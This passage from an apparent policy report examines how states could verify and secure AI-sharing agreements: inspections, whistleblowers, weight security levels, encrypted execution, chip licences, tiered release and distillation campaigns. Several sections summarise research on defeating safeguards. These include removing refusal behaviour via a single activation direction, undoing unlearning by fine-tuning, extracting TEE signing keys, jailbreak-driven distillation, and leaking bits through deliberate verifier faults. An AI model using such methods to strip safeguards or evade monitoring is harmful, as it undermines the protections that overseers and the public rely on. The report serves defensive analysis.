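Records also miss anything the supplier did before they began. A supplier could finish its best model the week before the taps are installed, store the weights and declare only what it trains afterwards. It could also leave chips it bought years earlier undeclared. Inspectors checking North Korea's initial nuclear report faced a similar problem, because they had to reconstruct work done before their first visit. AI inspectors could ask for old electricity bills, purchase orders and training logs, but a supplier would have had years to edit them. An agreement could require the supplier to declare every large model it has trained since a certain date, so that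 an undeclared one that surfaces later is clear evidence of a breach.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees can reveal some of what the chips cannot. An inspector who suspects that a training recipe is incomplete could question several engineers separately about which experiments failed, why they chose a particular setting, and what they would do differently next time. If two of them mention a technique that is missing from the documents, the inspector can ask about it. Honest engineers also forget things and disagree, so an inconsistency is a reason to look further, not proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help, but they warn that governments could abuse it.

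Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward when a secret involves many people. If 200 employees know about a withheld model and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance is 18 per cent. A large model needs engineers, operators and testers, so it is fairly hard to hide, but three people can keep a clever idea to themselves. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, although colleagues who share loyalties or fear the same police will tend to stay silent together.

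A good programme would tell staff exactly what the agreement covers, since someone who has never seen the list of promised models cannot know that one is missing. Baker and colleagues favour confidential reports on a narrow range of violations, so that an employee can alert inspectors without publishing the company's secrets. Employees also need protection from their own government, which may regard a report to foreign inspectors as espionage. This protection is the weakest part of the idea in any country that can stop its citizens from leaving.

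Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the supplier's permission. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, to see whether smugglers diverted them to China (Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025)). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power abroad. Research groups can also contribute. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

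The agencies best able to find a withheld American or Chinese model belong to the other great power. That power has its own reasons to accuse its rival and will seldom reveal its sources, so a small recipient cannot easily rely on its intelligence. Intelligence is most useful for deciding where inspectors should look. Nuclear inspectors might then collect a sample that any laboratory can test. In AI, the corresponding evidence would be undeclared chips, or an operator who could not account for a building's electricity use.

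### How inspection can expose secrets

The supplier has good reasons to resist these checks. A tap inside its data centre handles customers' messages and perhaps model weights, so a hostile state would want to control it. Even the number and location of the chips can be military secrets. The UN board describes this as a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is why the designs release hashes and verdicts instead of data.

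Like the speed limit in *AI 2040*, those precautions protect model weights better than they protect ideas. A verifier's computer in the sealed room could leak stolen information by deliberately reporting false faults, since each pass or fail can carry one bit. A 100-kilobyte description of an algorithm is 800,000 bits, which would take more than two years to send at a thousand audits a day, but a single important setting might need only a few dozen bits. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which the supplier may suspect the verifier.

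Inspectors can also remember what they see, which a splitter can't prevent. Automated checks reduce the number of people who enter the sealed room, but someone has to investigate when a check fails. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They are especially cautious about equipment that can shut chips down as well as monitor them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

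A leading state might accept this scrutiny from a rival that accepted the same in return. It has less reason to accept scrutiny from dozens of recipients that have no large data centres to open in exchange. The recipients could appoint one international agency to inspect for all of them, which would at least limit the number of outsiders inside the leading state's buildings.

Negotiators can also make the promise easier to check by narrowing it. If the supplier promises to share every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, inspectors can ignore small projects. At the 100,000-chip site, about 92 random samples would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden run of that size. A promise to share all relevant knowledge would justify searching every notebook and questioning every engineer, and even then the recipient could not be sure that it had everything.

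## Preventing misuse and onward transfer

Even after a supplier has delivered everything it promised, thieves may copy the model's weights, the recipient may remove its safeguards, or an official may pass a copy to a third country. The available protections depend on whether the weights are in storage, in use on a chip, publicly available, or still on the supplier's own machines.

### Guarding stored weights

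RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
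| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Ordinary good practice is enough for the first two levels. At the third, a developer has to keep few copies of the weights, limit how many staff can access them, and watch for insiders who misuse that access. The highest levels require strict physical isolation and tight limits on outgoing data. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

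Companies have improved their security since then, but mainly against criminals. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve certain access to weights. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for states, which roughly corresponds to RAND's third security level.

Sharing weights multiplies the risk of theft. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance per year of having its copy stolen. If the supplier keeps the only copy, the chance of theft within five years is about 10 per cent. If it also gives copies to ten partners with equally good security, the chance of theft from at least one of the 11 sites over the same period is 67 per cent. An agreement should therefore specify the security level that each recipient must meet, and require an outside team to try to break in before the weights arrive.

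### Running a model that its host cannot copy

The supplier can reduce this risk by sending weights that only approved machines can decrypt. This method, called encrypted execution, uses the same trusted execution environments that let a recipient confirm which model a supplier is running. In this case, the recipient owns the machine and the supplier wants to check it.

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends them to the recipient's data centre, but keeps the key.
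2. When a machine starts up, its processor sends the supplier's key server a signed attestation of the firmware and software it has loaded.
3. The server checks the attestation against a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only this protected environment can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the recipient's administrators are not supposed to be able to read.
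6. The approved program answers requests. It has no function for exporting or retraining the weights, and it deletes the key when the permitted period ends.

An approved program that gives the recipient only text leaks far less about the model than one that also returns scores or internal activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the detailed scores that the service returned with its answers. OpenAI then restricted what customers could see.

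Researchers have also shown three general kinds of attack on the protected processors themselves: measuring side effects such as timing and power use, disturbing the electrical supply to cause errors an attacker can exploit, and inserting a device between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used the third method to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign statements about themselves. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers also used such keys to defeat the checks that protect work on Nvidia's AI chips.

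Someone with a stolen signing key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and the supplier's server will then send it the decryption key for the weights. The attack requires physical access, which a recipient government has to every machine in its own data centre. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks.

Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals can reduce the risk of physical attacks on the hardware, especially if the supplier's staff help to watch the site. The supplier can also refuse to send keys to a compromised machine, although this protects only later models. For now, encrypted execution defends well against careless administrators and ordinary thieves, but a supplier should use it with a hostile state only for a model whose loss it could accept.

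### Limits built into the chips

A supplier may also want to control the chips, to stop a recipient from reselling them or using them for forbidden work. Some of the parts needed for this are already on the market.

| Limit | Available by 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Protected execution | A confidential-computing mode on Nvidia's H100 and later chips | A version that withstands an owner with a well-equipped laboratory |
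| Location check | Optional Nvidia monitoring software, which the owner installs | A check that the owner cannot remove |
| Expiring licence | Licences for software and for extra features on some processors | A licence without which an AI chip stops working |
| Use restriction | Chips with speed or networking reduced at the factory | Rules that the parties can change after delivery |

Most proposals for location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip must be no more than 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

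Installing the monitoring software Nvidia announced in December 2025 is voluntary, so it helps honest owners keep track of their chips but does not hinder smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for compulsory location checks on exported chips. Such checks would not reveal who was using a chip. A company in Shanghai can rent computing time in Malaysia without moving any hardware, so the cloud operator also has to know its customers.

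A chip with an expiring licence works until a certain date or for a certain number of operations, then needs a new licence signed by the supplier. James Petrie (2024) proposed adding this to existing chips through a firmware update, with licences that work without a network connection. If licences last 30 days, a smuggled chip will work for 15 more days on average. But chips already running older firmware are unaffected unless their owners agree to update them, and a flaw in the new firmware could let owners bypass the licence requirement.

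Restrictions on use are the least developed. Petrie and colleagues (2025) describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor inside a tamper-evident enclosure would check each job against agreed rules. It might limit the size of a cluster or block an unlicensed training run. However, the processor would have to detect forbidden work, and many harmful uses look like ordinary ones. A chip performs the same multiplications for a model that designs a vaccine as for one that designs a toxin, so chip-based rules are better suited to limiting how much computing is done than what it is used for.

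### Safeguards inside the model

If a recipient holds usable weights, any remaining technical protection has to be in the weights themselves. The usual protection is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection is easy to remove. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found one pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal. Removing that pattern stopped most refusals, with no retraining and little damage to the models' other abilities.

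Developers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. One approach, unlearning, alters a finished model so that it answers questions on a subject badly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. The knowledge had probably remained in the weights in a form the model no longer used.

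Another approach is to train the model to resist later tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In early tests, safeguards trained this way survived thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack, in some cases only a different random seed, could defeat them. Safeguards that hold only against the attacks the developer simulated are of little use against a government, which can try others.

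The best result so far comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

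That is a large improvement, but still a low barrier for a state. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could perform in under nine hours. The attacker's main difficulty would be collecting the 300 million tokens and knowing which were correct. That might stop an amateur but not a weapons laboratory.

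Filtering has two other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in the request, so giving it a search tool would restore some of what filtering removed. Filtering is also less suited to subjects that are hard to separate from the rest of the training data. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, but the skills needed to attack software are largely those needed to write and repair it.

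Removing subjects from a model also makes it less complete. A model without virology is less useful to a public health institute, and a recipient that discovers the gap later may suspect the supplier of sandbagging. The supplier should list the subjects it has filtered out, and could offer vetted institutes hosted access to an unfiltered version.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it once for every user, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. People who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old files. Some copies would probably remain even if nearly everyone cooperated. If 100 organisations hold copies and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of deleting them on request, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them do.

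This is the main argument for releasing models in tiers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some models will be too dangerous to open at first, and recommends risk assessments and more limited forms of release. OpenAI tried a simple version in 2019, when it published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest. An agreement between states could use four tiers:

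1. evaluators test the model, including after fine-tuning intended to make it dangerous;
2. vetted users get hosted access, while the supplier watches for misuse;
3. licensed organisations in each member state run encrypted copies;
4. the supplier publishes the weights, if the earlier tiers revealed no serious danger or if equally capable open models already exist.

OpenAI ran a test of the first kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for release.

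Such a test can underestimate the danger, because attackers will have better methods and more computing power in two years than the testers have now. The delay between tiers also helps defenders. If a hosted model can find thousands of flaws in common software, a few months of restricted access give them time to repair those flaws before anyone can run the model without supervision. They have less time if a rival publishes comparable weights in the meantime, which no supplier can prevent alone.

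### Copying a hosted model through its answers

Even if a supplier never releases a model's weights, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and many licences allow it. The dispute in 2026 concerns developers who distil a competitor's closed model against its terms of use.

Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using new, disguised methods. Both companies have commercial reasons to complain about cheaper rivals, but Anthropic's figures are specific enough for an outside auditor to check against the company's records.

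The White House made the same charge on April 23 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) to extract abilities from American models. He conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage that Asia Times quotes. The memorandum also warned that distillers can remove the original's safeguards, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

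NSTM-4 promised to share intelligence with American companies and to explore ways of holding distillers accountable, but The Next Web points out that it was a policy statement without sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that would go further by publishing a list of those responsible and authorising sanctions against them. A House committee advanced it the day before the memorandum. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should also address the link between distillation and advanced chips, since a developer needs computing power to use what it has copied.

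In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published more detailed accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies: the three that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Some shared premium subscriptions among whole teams, and some switched automatically to another route when a supplier blocked one.

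Some details in the advisory are questionable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot would have had to collect and use the data very quickly. These problems don't disprove the broader charge, which Anthropic's account records support, but they are a reason not to treat every detail as established.

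China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own efforts (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

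The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the American agencies accept that it can be legitimate, but this does not address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use. It is less clear whether breaking those terms amounts to theft, since the customer pays for the answers and the supplier keeps its model. An agreement between states should specify in advance whether a recipient may train models on the answers it receives, which models it may train, and how many answers it may use.

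### Detecting distillation

Suppliers look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because a campaign that spreads its requests over several services may look harmless to each company.

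Distillation is hard to detect from a single account. In the February figures, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Suppose a supplier has 50 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 50,000 honest ones. The supplier can improve on this by looking for groups of accounts that share payment details, networks or styles of request.

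Limits on volume are a weak defence against a distiller that wants to copy only one skill, because 1,000 good examples can be enough to fine-tune a capable model. Such a distiller might never send enough requests to attract attention. The exchanges that Anthropic counted could have supplied 16,000 sets of that size. Suppliers can make each answer less useful by hiding the model's detailed reasoning, but the American agencies report that distillers have found ways to extract it.

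A supplier can also examine a suspected copy afterwards. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up its habits or even call itself Claude. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because the public internet now contains a lot of text by Claude, which a developer could have collected innocently. A planted fingerprint that survives distillation would be better evidence, though a careful distiller can filter or rewrite the answers before training on them.

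The most troubling recommendation for foreign customers is that companies should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful. A ministry that sends many systematic requests, perhaps to check that it has the promised model, could look very much like a distiller. It would then get worse answers without being told, and would correctly conclude from its test that it was not getting the service it had bought. An agreement should forbid suppliers from secretly degrading responses to authorised recipients. The supplier could instead block a suspicious account or ask for an explanation, both of which the recipient would notice and could dispute.

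### End-use terms and re-export rules

Where technology cannot prevent misuse, an agreement has to rely on legal duties. The recipient can promise that only named organisations will use the material, at named sites and for listed purposes. It can also agree to keep records, admit auditors, report a theft within a few days, and pass nothing on without the supplier's written consent.

American nuclear law offers a model for the last of these duties. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country that receives nuclear material from the United States must guarantee that it will not transfer the material without American consent. If the country explodes a nuclear device or abandons international safeguards, the United States can demand the material back. A similar right of return could work for chips, but it would be of little use for model weights because the recipient could return one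 copy and keep another. An AI agreement therefore needs penalties that do not depend on getting anything back.

Export law extends such duties to people who never signed the agreement. American re-export rules apply to American goods wherever they are, and to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. In 2023 the Commerce Department fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion. Deliberate offenders can face up to 20 years in prison. The maximum fine for a civil violation in 2025 was about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger.

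A fine of twice the value of an illegal sale deters a smuggler only if the chance of being caught is high. If inspectors catch one illegal sale in five, the expected fine is 40 per cent of the value of each sale, which a smuggler could recover by raising the price. Audits therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's policy has been to restrict a company's trade if its government blocks an inspection for 60 days, and to consider putting the company on a stricter blacklist after another 60 days. This gives the company a reason to press its government to admit the inspectors.

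American export law generally does not cover published technology and software that anyone can obtain. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, and the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A supplier that publishes weights therefore gives up most of its legal control over onward transfer as well as its technical control.

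### The San Francisco Declaration

Some governments have begun to treat onward transfer as a shared problem. On November 15, 2026, members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), followed the *Financial Times* in counting nine. The newspaper's list omits Singapore, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

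The official text quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) covers two kinds of asset. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military, intelligence or economic advantage. This definition is broad enough to cover model weights and training methods as well as chips. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy networks and digital platforms.

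The signatories promise to strengthen enforcement of their national rules, and affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They propose five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and technology security. But *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, points out that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. If one signatory refuses to sell a chip to a suspect buyer, the buyer may therefore still get it legally through another.

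The group is also smaller than the initiative behind it. According to ITIF (2026), 25 countries had signed the original *Pax Silica Declaration* by August. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the new declaration within days, although some EU members worried that its broad terms would restrict their freedom to regulate technology. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on December 3, still reported ten signatories. Dutch participation would matter most for chips, because ASML's lithography machines come from the Netherlands.

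In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system to verify sensitive cargo that would address onward transfer directly. It would start in Panama and could receive up to $50 million. The system would combine cryptographic checks on shipments with customs and shipping records, so that inspectors could concentrate on suspicious cargo. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. The system might catch diverted servers, but model weights can also be sent across borders over the internet, where cargo checks would not detect them.

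*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the declaration as an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. Excluding China does make enforcement harder, because many of the transfers that the signatories fear would end in China, and Beijing has no reason to help trace chips or weights under rules written against it.

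### When safeguards look like spying

A recipient may see the same safeguards as a way for the supplier to monitor it or shut down its systems. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The regulator published no evidence of any, but a government faced with proposals for compulsory tracking can reasonably ask what else the hardware might do.

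The United States has the same worry about its own suppliers. In an early June 2026 memorandum, President Trump required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had no comparable protection when they lost access a week later.

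Several design choices can limit how much the supplier sees of the recipient's work. A misuse filter can run inside the protected machine and report to the supplier only how many requests it blocked. The recipient can control the machine's outside connection and allow only licence messages of a fixed size through. A machine that sends one kilobyte a month can leak at most about 8,000 bits in that time, which is enough for a password or a short note but not for a ministry's files. These measures also deprive the supplier of detailed records that would help it recognise a new kind of misuse.

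The power to cut off access is harder to divide. One option is to split the licence-signing key among five parties so that any three can issue a licence. Neither the supplier nor the recipient could then decide alone whether the service continues. But if the other three parties are close allies of the supplier and rely on it for their own chips, they may vote as it wishes.

The parties also have to decide what happens when they disagree about renewing a licence. If licences lapse unless three parties sign, a party that wants to end the service only has to persuade enough of the others not to sign. If licences renew automatically unless three parties object, the supplier has to win votes to end the service, and a recipient that is misusing the model keeps it during the dispute. Automatic renewal makes sense for a model that runs hospitals and tax offices, where a sudden stop would do more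 harm than a few weeks of misuse. For a model that can attack power grids, most suppliers would insist that licences lapse by default, and a recipient that accepts this rule should not build anything essential on that model.
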